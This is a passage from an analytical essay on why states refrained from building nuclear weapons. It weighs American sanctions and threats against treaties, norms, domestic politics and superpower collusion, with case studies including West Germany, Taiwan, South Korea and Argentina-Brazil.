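Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) is the main statistical test. It tests whether the selection effect that Drezner studied in trade disputes also appears in nuclear history, and predicts that the governments that never start a nuclear weapons programme will be those that depend most on the United States.

American pressure works only if governments believe the threat. A president who discovers an ally's weapons programme will often have a reason to overlook it, and Congress made that harder by writing penalties into law from the mid-1970s. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) explains that if reliable information shows a state has done something these laws cover, the president must make a formal determination and cannot decline to apply them. One of these laws, the Glenn Amendment, cuts off a wide range of assistance and trade if a state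 without nuclear weapons acquires one.

Miller used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and his own data set of American nonproliferation sanctions. He measured dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. His theory implies that dependent states should have become less likely to start weapons programmes, but only once the threat of sanctions was credible. The timing matters because troops and aid also reassure the countries that receive them. If dependent states had abstained only because they felt safe, they should have abstained just as often before the sanctions laws existed.

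According to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller's research, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980. After 1980 only Iran and Iraq did, and neither depended much on the United States. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller concludes that the deterrent effect of sanctions largely explains the decline.

How much the threat can explain depends on which states stopped starting programmes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 programmes began before the laws and 2 began after them, both in states that did not depend on the United States. The same totals can conceal very different histories:

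| | Started before, dependent states | Started before, other states | Started after, dependent states | Started after, other states | Drop that the threat explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Up to 10 of 10 |
| Second history | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 | About 2 of 10 |

In the second history, programmes also fell from 6 to 2 among states with little to fear from Washington, so something other than American sanctions reduced them. If that cause affected dependent states equally, it would have cut their programmes from 6 to 2 as well, and the threat of sanctions would explain only the loss of the last 2. Miller's statistical results suggest that the real history was closer to the first history. But so few programmes began after 1980 that a few cases strongly affect the results.

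Other things also changed in the 1970s. Fuhrmann suspects that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may pick up some of the effect of the NPT. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, notes that the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group at around the same time, which made a bomb harder to build. Miller partly answers Fuhrmann by finding a similar pattern when he accounts for NPT membership, and it isn't obvious why export controls would have held back dependent states in particular. A more serious possibility is that governments that wanted American trade and investment had domestic reasons for avoiding the bomb, and would have avoided it without any threat.

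Sanctions against programmes already under way have rarely worked. In his book, Miller counts three successes in 22 such cases, or about 14%. Washington failed with South Africa between 1975 and 1982, with Pakistan in 1977–78 and with North Korea from 2002. According to his theory, such sanctions can succeed only if the government did not expect them or if they hurt more than it expected. He argues that Taiwan and South Korea did not expect sanctions, because both started their programmes before the laws made the threat credible.

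Because of the selection effect, we cannot tell from the low success rate whether threats worked. The evidence that they did is the pattern of which states started a programme. It is less clear whether rewards would have worked as well. Miller thinks they are less effective than sanctions, and cites France and Pakistan, which continued their programmes despite American offers. Coe replies that both governments expected to receive the benefits whatever they did, so the offers gave them no reason to stop.

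### West Germany

The CIA thought West Germany was almost certain to build a bomb if France built one. In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to develop nuclear weapons on West German soil. According to *The Long Shadow of the Past*, an account of the country's nuclear debates, this was a precondition for joining NATO and rearming. The promise did not cover weapons that West Germany might get from others or help to make abroad.

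The West German government remained interested in having its own nuclear weapons even though American protection was about as strong as protection gets. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, notes that Washington gave West Germany a formal treaty guarantee, stationed hundreds of thousands of troops there, kept nuclear weapons in the country, and gave West German soldiers physical access to them.

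Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that a state in a dangerous place can never be sure its protector will stay, so it will want the bomb as well as the protector's guarantee. To stop it, the protector has to threaten to leave if the ally builds a bomb and promise to stay if it does not. The threat is useless without the promise, because an ally that expects to be alone anyway loses nothing by building. How well this works depends on how much the ally needs the protector's forces.

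Gerzhoy counts 27 states under American protection during the Cold War, 12 of which explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Protection alone did not stop those 12 from doing so, but this does not show that it was useless, because the states that most needed protection also had the most reason to want a bomb.

When Kennedy met Adenauer on 21 November 1961, he asked whether the chancellor was still committed to the 1954 pledge, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. He also told the British that he would consider "hauling out" of Europe if Bonn broke its word. History News Network's *Documents show that JFK was worried that Germany might build nukes* describes this as a private threat. The threat is weak evidence of what drove decisions in Bonn because Kennedy made it to the British, but Miller finds Gerzhoy's mix of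 archival documents and earlier histories convincing on that point.

Washington found the promise half of the bargain harder to get right. In the early 1960s it proposed a Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries. The fleet would have given West Germany a limited say over Western nuclear weapons. When the Johnson administration dropped the plan, Bonn began to show interest in nuclear weapons again. Miller takes this as a sign that troops and consultation were not enough to reassure the West Germans, and argues that Gerzhoy's theory doesn't specify what would have been enough.

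*The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American briefing paper written for the trip to Adenauer's funeral, reported that West Germany objected to the treaty because it was reluctant to give up access to nuclear arms permanently while Moscow still blocked German reunification. The West Germans saw little benefit in the treaty but knew they would face tremendous pressure to sign. Senior officials in Bonn disagreed about what to do, and the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* records that their disagreements deepened after Soviet forces crushed the Prague Spring in August 1968.

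The election of September 1969 settled whether West Germany would sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Payne (2026) recounts in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* that the finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, led the opposition because he feared the treaty would leave Germany "boxed in". The foreign minister, Willy Brandt, led the supporters. He became chancellor after the election and signed. American threats probably explain why West Germany never started a national weapons programme, and they made refusing the treaty look damaging. They do not explain why Bonn signed when it did, or why a large part of its political class had come to think signing was right.

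### Taiwan

Taiwan is a clearer case of enforcement, because Washington stopped actual nuclear work there and had to do so more than once. China's 1964 test gave Taiwan an obvious motive to seek a bomb. By November 1972 the CIA was assessing Taiwan's capabilities and intentions, and American officials visited in 1973 to investigate its nuclear plans. That November, the American embassy reported that Taiwan's foreign minister had reaffirmed a decision not to acquire a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium that can be used in a bomb from spent reactor fuel.

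Despite the assurance, the State Department was again cabling the embassy about Taiwan's intentions in September 1976. That month Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised the American ambassador that there would be no reprocessing. The following year the United States demanded that Taiwan end all work related to reprocessing and suspend operation of its research reactor. Taiwan gave in. It had little choice, since it relied on the United States for weapons and for the fuel in its nuclear power stations.

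Taiwan resumed work in the 1980s and was building a small secret facility for extracting plutonium when Chang Hsien-yi left for the United States in January 1988. Chang was a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute and had been passing information to the CIA. American officials then pressed Taipei to abandon the project and shut the reactor down permanently, and Taipei did both.

Miller's thesis uses Taiwan as an example of how a credible threat can stop a running programme when the government depends on the United States and has underestimated the risk of sanctions. That fits the 1970s well, but the 1980s are harder to explain. By then the sanctions laws were in force, Washington had already forced Taiwan to back down once, and Taiwan was still dependent, so according to the theory it should not have tried again. Perhaps it expected to keep the work secret, or wanted to be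 able to build a bomb quickly without having one. Either way, fear of penalties was not enough to deter it, and Washington needed an informant to find out about the work.

### Bringing states into the treaty

Gibbons asks instead why states accepted the rules of the nonproliferation regime. Her answer depends on how "embedded" each state was in the American-led order. Sukin (2023), reviewing *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, explains that a state is more embedded the more closely its preferences and values match those of the United States. The levels are high, moderate, weak and antagonistic.

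In Gibbons's theory, the less embedded a state is in the American-led order, the more Washington has to do to win its cooperation. Shaw (2022), in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, describes the four tools: low-cost diplomacy, such as messages from American embassies; high-cost diplomacy, such as direct requests from one national leader to another; positive inducements, such as help with civilian nuclear power; and coercion, such as threats to withhold aid. The theory holds that highly embedded states need only low-cost diplomacy, while coercion is used on antagonistic states and often fails.

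She tested this on eleven decisions by five countries. Each concerned joining the NPT, its permanent extension in 1995, or the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Sauer accepts that seven of the eleven show American influence, counts three as failures, and considers one doubtful.

| | Joining the NPT | Permanent extension, 1995 | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
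| Japan | Influence | Influence | Influence |
| Indonesia | Influence | Failure | Influence |
| Egypt | Influence | Failure | Failure |
| South Africa | Not studied | Influence | Not studied |
| Cuba | Doubtful | Not studied | Not studied |

Washington's failure to win over Indonesia or Egypt in 1995 mattered less than it seems. American officials persuaded South Africa not to back Indonesia's demands for disarmament measures, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still became permanent.

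The doubtful case is Cuba, which announced in September 2002 that it would join the NPT. Four months earlier John Bolton, a senior State Department official, had accused it of having a biological weapons programme, while the United States was threatening to attack Iraq over such weapons. Gibbons thinks that Cuba gave in to fear. Sauer points out that Cuba was also short of energy and had decided to explore nuclear power, which would be a peaceful reason to join. Gibbons replies that governments very rarely admit to giving way under pressure, especially from an old enemy. That is true, so Cuba's silence about American pressure is not evidence for either view.

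Seven out of eleven is a respectable score, but it may not show American influence. If embeddedness measures how far a state already shares American preferences, then quick agreement by a highly embedded state may be what Keohane calls harmony, in which neither side has to adjust. The state might have agreed no matter who asked. Influence is easier to see where the state was reluctant. Japan is a useful case because it hesitated despite being highly embedded, and Gibbons thinks it might have ratified sooner if Nixon had taken more interest.

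The eleven decisions also concern agreements, so they help explain the number of nuclear states only if the NPT itself reduced proliferation. Miller says that quantitative studies have repeatedly found that it did, even after allowing for the kind of state that joins. Sauer is not convinced that Washington deserves the credit, and Michal Onderco, another reviewer, argues that the book understates how much help Washington had. European governments did much of the persuading in 1995 and pressed the post-Soviet states to give up their weapons. Gibbons agrees that she could have given this more attention. She also says that the regime needs a powerful backer to bring in members and enforce the rules, though it doesn't have to be the United States.

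### When a request is a threat

Gibbons argues that Washington rarely used coercion and mostly relied on persuasion and rewards. If that is right, nuclear restraint depended heavily on American power but little on enforcement. Miller sees coercion in most of Gibbons's chapters. The United States and Canada implied to Japan that it could lose its supplies of nuclear technology if it did not ratify the NPT. American pressure was decisive in Indonesia, and Washington also threatened Egypt and South Africa. Miller doubts that even a personal appeal from an American leader is free of any implied threat, because the other government will wonder how refusing would affect the relationship.

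In her response in Craig and colleagues' roundtable, Gibbons largely concedes the point. She says it would probably be more accurate to call many of the tools coercive, and to distinguish the public coercion that Washington reserves for antagonistic states and those with weak ties to it from the private coercion it uses on closer partners. Sukin mentions a case that fits this revised view better than Gibbons's original one. In the 1970s, American threats to withdraw military support were probably instrumental in getting South Korea, a valued ally, to join the NPT.

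An implied threat should count as enforcement if the target government expected a penalty for refusing and that expectation changed its decision. Japan meets the first condition because it stood to lose nuclear supplies it already had. The second is harder to check without the target's own records. Onderco notes that Gibbons works mainly from American archives and often lacks the perspective of the countries Washington was trying to persuade.

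Not every request from a much stronger state is a threat. If every such request were, no agreement with the United States could be voluntary, and the claim that restraint depended on enforcement would be true by definition. Egypt has refused the Additional Protocol, yet for most of that time it has received more than a billion dollars a year in American military aid. Egyptian officials either did not expect to lose the aid or were willing to risk it, and other governments may have felt just as free when they agreed to American requests. The evidence of enforcement is strong for Taiwan, fairly strong for West Germany and Japan, and weak for states already close to Washington that agreed through routine diplomacy.

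## Nuclear restraint that American pressure does not explain

### Sweden, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa

Sweden had the scientists and industry to build a bomb, and because it was neutral, it had no American alliance that Washington could threaten to end. Sweden kept a weapons programme until 1972, according to *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008). In 1963 Prime Minister Tage Erlander told the Americans that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons quickly and easily. He said Sweden had no wish to do so, but that its choice would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. He hoped an agreement among the great powers would spare his government the decision.

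Historians disagree about how much the United States influenced Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons. Some point out that it sold Sweden cheap reactor fuel on condition that none went into weapons, and that Swedish officers privately expected Western help in a war. Others give more weight to opposition within Erlander's Social Democratic party and to the armed forces' fear that a bomb would use up the money for aircraft and ships. Neither the fuel nor the expected help was a threat, so even the first view gives little support to the idea that the United States forced Sweden to abstain. Erlander's remark does suggest that American pressure may have had an indirect effect. If Sweden would have followed West Germany in acquiring nuclear weapons, American threats against West Germany also helped to restrain Sweden.

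Argentina and Brazil come closer to free cooperation than any other pair of states. In the 1970s both had military governments, refused to join the NPT and wanted their own plants for enriching uranium. The United States cut back nuclear supplies to both after 1978, but both built the plants anyway. In the 1980s their new civilian presidents began to visit each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 the two countries promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency to check, with inspectors from each country examining the other's sites. This is roughly what Axelrod recommends based on his model, because a state that is caught quickly has little time to profit from cheating.

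Restraint may also have been fairly easy. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) quotes Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." If everyone in Brazil had agreed with him, the inspections would only have confirmed what both countries already wanted. But the agreement did restrain parts of the Brazilian military, which had been working in secret and had apparently dug a deep shaft for a nuclear test. President Fernando Collor publicly closed the shaft in 1990.

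Argentina and Brazil were deep in debt and wanted loans and technology that Washington could help them get or block. This leverage explains their later decisions to join the NPT (Argentina in 1995, Brazil in 1998) better than it explains their mutual inspections, because Washington had asked them to join the treaty, while the joint inspection agency was their own idea. By 1995 Argentina was also openly seeking closer relations with the United States.

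South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. American sanctions had failed to stop the programme, which produced six bombs. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction soon after taking office in 1989, took the country into the NPT in 1991 and disclosed the programme in 1993. When he took office, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet threat was fading, so the bombs had lost most of their military purpose. His government was also preparing to negotiate an end to white minority rule, and it may not have wanted its successors to inherit the bombs.

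Verdier says American diplomacy played an important role in South Africa's disarmament. American diplomats mediated the 1988 settlement that sent Cuban troops home and removed a reason for having the bomb. The heavy sanctions that Congress imposed in 1986 gave the government another reason to end its isolation, but they were a response to apartheid. American power therefore helped, but mostly not through threats over the bomb.

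### Governments that did not want a bomb

Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) compares nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and finds that restraint depended mainly on how their rulers stayed in power. Leaders who relied on exports and foreign investment had good reason to avoid a bomb, because it would alarm investors and upset trading partners. Those who relied on protected industries, the army and national self-sufficiency had less to lose by building one. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan grew rich through exports and ended up without nuclear weapons, while North Korea closed itself off and built them. Egypt's interest in nuclear weapons faded as President Anwar Sadat opened the economy.

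South Korea and Taiwan are difficult cases for Solingen's explanation because they were already exporting heavily when they tried to get the bomb in the 1970s. When South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, according to Verdier, Washington blocked the deal by threatening to withhold fuel and equipment from a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its troops in the country. An open economy had not removed the wish for a bomb, but it may have made the American threat more effective. Solingen's explanation and Miller's overlap here, because an exporting government has a lot to lose whether the penalty comes from investors or from Washington. Separating the two would require open economies that traded mainly with countries other than the United States. Sweden was one, and it abstained from building a bomb, but a single case is weak evidence.

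Jacques Hymans's *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) argues that very few leaders want nuclear weapons, even in countries that could build them, because nobody can foresee what a bomb will do to a country's position. The exceptions are leaders Hymans calls oppositional nationalists, who intensely fear an outside enemy and feel sure their nation can match it. He looked for this combination in the speeches of leaders in France, Australia, Argentina and India. In his account, even Argentina's generals did not want a bomb, and they refused to join the NPT out of national pride.

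If Hymans is right that few leaders want the bomb, Washington had far fewer governments to restrain than the list of capable states suggests. But even if such leaders are rare, many states could still have one at some point. If 40 states could build a bomb, each had ten leaders in sixty years, and 5% of leaders wanted one, the chance that a given state had at least one such leader would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That would be about 16 of the 40 states. Some of these leaders would lose office before they could build a bomb. John Gorton of Australia, one of Hymans's examples, wanted to keep the nuclear option open but fell from power in 1971, and a later government ratified the NPT. Miller credits American efforts with stopping Australia. Both explanations may be right, since pressure has to hold only until a more cautious leader takes over.

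Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) argues that the treaty and the movement behind it changed how governments thought having a bomb would make them look. In the 1950s it was a mark of a modern great power, and many Swedish politicians discussed it as one more weapon, but it later became the mark of an outlaw. Rublee distinguishes among governments that came to believe a bomb was wrong or useless, those that still found it attractive but feared disapproval, and those that copied countries they admired.

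Fear of disapproval is hard to tell apart from fear of a penalty. A study prepared for the Japanese government in the late 1960s advised against nuclear weapons partly because they would isolate Japan diplomatically. Isolation could have meant losing respect or losing American protection and fuel. Defenders of American power can add, largely correctly, that the United States did much to build the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons. The norm needed that support in 1968, but it may since have become strong enough to last without it.

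Smith (1987), in *Explaining the non-proliferation regime*, argued that neither power nor selfish interest could account for the regime's creation and survival, and that theorists should pay more attention to knowledge and learning. Canada's response to India's 1974 nuclear test illustrates such learning. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied with only India's promise of peaceful use as a safeguard. Having learned that a promise was not enough, Canada suspended its existing supply agreements and imposed much stricter conditions. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme after the 1991 Gulf War similarly led governments to give IAEA inspectors wider access.

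Learning explains why governments wanted better rules, but not why reluctant ones accepted them. Canada could tighten controls on its own exports, but a buyer refused by one exporter could go to another unless the exporters reached an agreement. American pressure on the other suppliers helped produce that agreement.

### What the treaty itself changed

If membership of the NPT made states less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, the credit does not all belong to pressure on individual governments. The obvious test is to compare members with non-members, but states that never wanted a bomb had the least reason to stay out. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that the treaty has no effect at all, and that any state tempted by the bomb has a 10% chance of pursuing one in a given year:

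| | States | Tempted states | Average yearly chance of pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| Non-members | 20 | 10 | 5% |

Members look five times as restrained, even though the treaty has not restrained any of them. The difference disappears if we compare only tempted members with tempted non-members, because both have a 10% chance.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, tries to compare members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with similar non-members, counting each country in each year as a separate case. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an explanation of the study from CSIS, a Washington research centre, they matched members to non-members using each country's estimated probability of ratifying the treaty, along with other characteristics. Among the matched cases,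 the yearly chance of pursuing a bomb was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. If those chances stayed constant, about half of the non-members would pursue a bomb within ten years, compared with about 11% of the members.

This effect is large, whereas earlier studies were divided. Of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. But matching can only account for differences that are measured. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to hide it, so some pairs that seem alike may not be. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS nevertheless warns that the treaty's true effect may be impossible to identify statistically, because governments did not join at random.

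The treaty's historical record has a similar weakness, because it excludes the states that most wanted nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* points out that no state has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew a few years before its first test.

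Even if the treaty had a real effect, it may not have worked through free cooperation. Inspections reassure a government that its neighbours are not building a bomb, which removes one reason to build its own. They also help Washington identify whom to punish. *Signing Away the Bomb* (Kaplow, 2023) combines statistical tests with a study of government deliberations, and finds that the treaty slowed proliferation even though enforcement against violators was inconsistent. This suggests that reassurance explains part of the effect, although a government may still fear a penalty that is imposed only some of the time. Kaplow also finds that the regime encouraged nuclear latency, the civilian know-how that shortens the path to a weapon, so some members have given up the bomb while becoming more able to make one.

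### Two superpowers, each restraining its own side

Moscow had as much reason as Washington to limit the number of nuclear states. Carnegie Endowment (2010) notes that each superpower protected many non-nuclear countries, which did not need their own bombs as long as they trusted their protector.

Verdier models the treaty as a contract that the nuclear powers offer to everyone else. Let *z* be what a state gains by having a bomb when its rival has none, which is also what it loses if only the rival has one. Let *c* be the cost of building a bomb, *a* the reward for joining the treaty and *d* the penalty for staying out. The state joins if *a* + *d* is at least *z* − *c*. Suppose that *c* is 4, *a* is 1 and *d* is 2. A state with a mild rivalry, where *z* is 3, would not build a bomb even without a treaty. If *z* is 7, the state will join on the standard terms. If *z* is 10, it needs another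 3, perhaps a promise of protection or a private threat. If *z* is 20, it needs another 13, and the nuclear powers may decide that this is too much and instead leave it outside the treaty and punish it.

Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single player, so the model leaves out their dealings with one another. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) examines those dealings. It combines two older accounts of the NPT, one that describes it as a grand bargain most states accepted willingly and another that describes it as a cartel the nuclear powers imposed.

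In their account, most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers and will abstain if their rivals do. A few states want a bomb whatever the others do. Somebody has to stop those few, because if they succeed, other states will begin to abandon their restraint. Suppose there are five such states, stopping each takes 2 units of effort, and success is worth 8 units of effort to each superpower. A superpower acting alone would spend 10 units and end up 2 worse off. If the two split the work, each spends 5 and ends up 3 better off. But if 20 states needed stopping, each superpower would have to spend 20, and neither would bother. The cartel is worthwhile to the superpowers only because most states comply willingly, and those states are willing because the cartel deals with the rest.

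Each superpower also has to trust the other to restrain its own clients. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich quotes Coe and Vaynman's view that the superpowers could have pushed the treaty forward in the 1950s, but each saw more to gain from letting certain clients have the bomb. The superpowers changed course after France and China went nuclear and became much harder to manage. Coe and Vaynman call their understanding collusion because the superpowers reached it in private and at other countries' expense.

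They tested the theory on data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or obey the treaty, and found support for its predictions. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, agrees that the superpowers colluded but does not accept the theory's explanation. He thinks Moscow's main concern was always West Germany, and that the superpowers came to terms because each had become able to destroy the other. Cooperation on nonproliferation was partly a result of that wider settlement. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said openly that the treaty was aimed at West Germany, and that a nuclear India or Pakistan would cause no serious international tension.

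Miller gives Washington more of the credit and sees it as generally in the lead. His view is supported by the fact that Washington wrote automatic penalties into law and stopped the programmes in Taiwan and South Korea. Bell (2023) counts cooperation with Moscow among the successes of American policy, which would make the Soviet Union a partner that Washington recruited. But even if Washington led, it needed Moscow's help. It had no means of restraining Poland or East Germany, and it could hardly have held West Germany back for long if Moscow had armed those two countries.

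The collusion theory is less useful for the years after 1991, when one of the two partners had collapsed and the treaty still became permanent. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe expects great powers to limit proliferation best when there is only one of them, and worst when there are several. Rival great powers find it harder to close the market, and countries that want nuclear technology can play competing suppliers off against each other.

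Collusion fits neither side of the original dispute. The restrained countries faced real enforcement, but no hegemon held the two enforcers to their bargain, and each kept it only while the other did. Collusion is a closer precedent for a joint American-Chinese arrangement on AI than American dominance is.

### Where American opposition failed or lapsed

American pressure did not stop France from building nuclear weapons. France should have been easier to restrain than most states, because it was an ally and partly depended on others for uranium. Smith recounts that France tried to buy Canadian uranium without restrictions in 1956 and again in 1965, and that both sales fell through after the United States objected. In 1965 Washington also blocked a sale of American computers that could have helped the weapons programme. But France had its own mines and access to others in its former colonies.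 It tested a bomb in 1960 and went on to build a full arsenal.

Washington later adapted its unwritten understanding with Israel to Pakistan and South Africa, asking each government not to test its weapons or declare that it had them. Research by Or Rabinowitz and Miller, which Maddux and Macdonald discuss, treats these deals as a form of nonproliferation policy, since an open test might have pushed neighbours to follow. Bell also lists them as successes. The deals may well have limited the damage, but Washington had wanted no bomb at all, so calling them successes sets a low standard. President Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

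Both superpowers followed the same pattern with India. Moscow declined to criticize India's 1974 test. West Germany had by then signed the NPT, and a nuclear India might help balance China. When India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on both but waived nearly all of them by the end of the year. In the following decade, President George W. Bush agreed to civilian nuclear cooperation with India, which still had not signed the NPT. Nuti concludes that both superpowers pursued nonproliferation only when nothing more urgent was at stake.

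North Korea was never an American friend, so indulgence can't explain the failure to restrain its nuclear programme. It had been a Soviet client, and Verdier argues that losing Soviet protection around 1990 made it speed up the programme. This supports Coe and Vaynman, because the Soviet Union was no longer there to restrain North Korea, and the United States hardly traded with it and so had little to take away.

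Such lapses weaken the case that only American enforcement kept other states from building bombs. Washington's waivers for its friends should have made the rule much weaker, yet other states did not rush to build bombs. Pakistan did respond to India, but Egypt did not build a bomb in response to Israel's. American diplomacy also helped restrain Egypt, partly by passing on assurances that Israel would not "introduce" nuclear weapons to the region. This was reassurance rather than enforcement, and it coincided with Egypt's own turn towards trade and investment.

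### Dividing the credit

A rough division of the credit for the best-known cases looks like this:

| States that gave up or did without the bomb | Main causes | American threats |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, South Korea | American threats, backed by dependence on American protection and trade | Probably decisive |
| West Germany | American threats and protection, Soviet pressure, domestic politics | Important |
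| Moscow's allies in Eastern Europe | Soviet control and protection | No direct part |
| Sweden | Domestic opposition, cost, changing norms | Indirect, through West Germany |
| Egypt | Economic opening, reassurance about Israel | Minor |
| Argentina, Brazil | Mild rivalry, new governments, mutual inspection | Minor |
| South Africa | End of the military threat and of white rule | Minor |

On this reading, American threats alone probably prevented about three nuclear arsenals, or perhaps four with Japan, far fewer than the 20 or more governments that took a first step toward nuclear weapons and stopped. Counting the allies that abstained because they felt protected would considerably raise the share of restraint due to the United States, but not the share due to enforcement.

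The count understates the effect of American threats, because the states they stopped were in dangerous places. A West German bomb might have led to a Swedish one and would have alarmed Moscow more than any other country's. A Taiwanese or South Korean bomb would have made it harder for Japan to abstain. Preventing three arsenals could easily have prevented six or seven in all. Nobody can measure this, but it is the best argument for giving Washington more credit than the table suggests.

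The best cases of free cooperation were fairly easy ones. Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since 1852, and South Africa disarmed once its enemies were leaving. India and Pakistan, by contrast, had fought repeatedly, and both superpowers were often willing to overlook their nuclear programs. The two countries did not restrain each other, and both built the bomb.

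## Nuclear restraint when American protection weakened

The times when Washington pulled back from its allies help to show how much their restraint depended on American power.

### What each account predicts

If American protection kept allies from building nuclear weapons, allies that stop trusting it should become more interested in building them. Defense One's *Why Trump’s Retreat from US Allies Could Have Nuclear Consequences* argues that nobody should be shocked if an ally now starts a weapons programme or restarts an old one. The enforcement account predicts much the same, since, as Gerzhoy argued, a threat to withdraw protection has little effect on an ally that expects to be abandoned anyway. If norms, inspections or self-interest restrained allies, most should go on abstaining. Keohane's claim that institutions can outlast the hegemon that built them also implies that the NPT should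 hold, at least for a while.

An ally's nuclear restraint could depend on American protection and still survive a lot of doubt about that protection. Suppose an ally values reliable protection at 10 and a bomb of its own, after costs, at 6. If it builds the bomb, it loses the protection and suffers sanctions that reduce the bomb's value to 4. If it abstains, its protection is worth 10*q*, where *q* is the chance that the United States would come to its defence. It therefore abstains as long as *q* is at least 40%. Its trust can fall from 90% to 50% without any change in policy, but a further fall to 30% would lead it to build. A government that thinks a bomb would cost more than it is worth will abstain whatever *q* is. While trust is falling but still above 40%, both governments abstain, so an outside observer can't tell which one depends on American protection.

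An ally that stops short of building a bomb may still talk about one, hedge, or start a programme. Talk means public argument by politicians and officials. Hedging means acquiring technology that would shorten the path to a weapon, such as uranium enrichment, without deciding to build one. A programme is work a government has ordered with a weapon in mind. A worried ally may talk or hedge partly to get more protection, so neither shows that restraint has failed.

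### South Korea and France

Under the Nixon Doctrine, announced in 1969, the United States would keep its treaty commitments and its nuclear umbrella but expected Asian allies to provide most of the troops for their own defence. In July 1970 Washington told South Korea that it would withdraw troops, and the 7th Infantry Division, one of two American divisions in the country, left in 1971. According to the encyclopedia article *South Korea and weapons of mass destruction*, the South Korean government first considered its own nuclear programme after the 1970 notice.

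Early in 1972 President Park Chung-hee ordered the official in charge of the defence industry to obtain nuclear weapons technology. South Korea negotiated with Canada for a reactor and with France for a reprocessing plant. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*, an analysis of a 1978 CIA report, dates Park's authorization of a programme to late 1974 and describes its aim as a long-term nuclear option. But the Wilson Center's *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* describes a secret report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger which claimed that Park had told his scientists to build bombs by 1977.

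The Ford administration first received intelligence about South Korea's nuclear weapons work in the autumn of 1974, according to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017). South Korea ratified the NPT the following April, but Park continued to pursue the French plant. Washington put strong pressure on him and also pressed his suppliers. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* credits the Canadian and French governments with helping to stop the sale. Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December.

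South Korea's own files support the American account. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon 2008) reports that documents released by the foreign ministry in Seoul attribute Park's decision to abandon the weapons program to strong American opposition. Because this evidence comes from the target government, South Korea is one of the best examples of enforcement. But Washington's promise to keep troops in the country increased South Korea's trust in American protection as well as the penalty for building nuclear weapons.

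Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* finds that some South Korean nuclear activity continued after 1976, partly in response to the planned withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and the 2nd Infantry Division. President Carter took office in 1977 determined to reduce American forces in South Korea, but Park and Carter's advisers resisted, according to History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted*. Carter shelved the troop withdrawal in 1979.

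South Korea therefore responded as the protection account predicts to two American withdrawals, one carried out and one planned but mostly not carried out. But the Nixon Doctrine applied to other Asian allies too, and Australia ratified the NPT in 1973 and Japan in 1976. South Korea had a hostile neighbour across a land border, a leader who could order secret work without facing voters, and a visible loss of American troops. Doubt about American protection probably leads to a nuclear weapons programme only when conditions like these are also present.

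France is a weaker example, although people often cite it. During the Suez crisis in 1956, the United States used economic pressure to make Britain and France withdraw from Egypt, while the Soviet Union threatened them with nuclear weapons. The crisis convinced many French politicians that they could not rely on the United States, and support for a bomb grew. But France had begun secret weapons work in 1954, so Suez accelerated a programme that already existed. American opposition to the programme didn't last. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation* (2026) notes that the United States secretly gave France technical help with its arsenal in the 1970s.

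### Three weakening foundations

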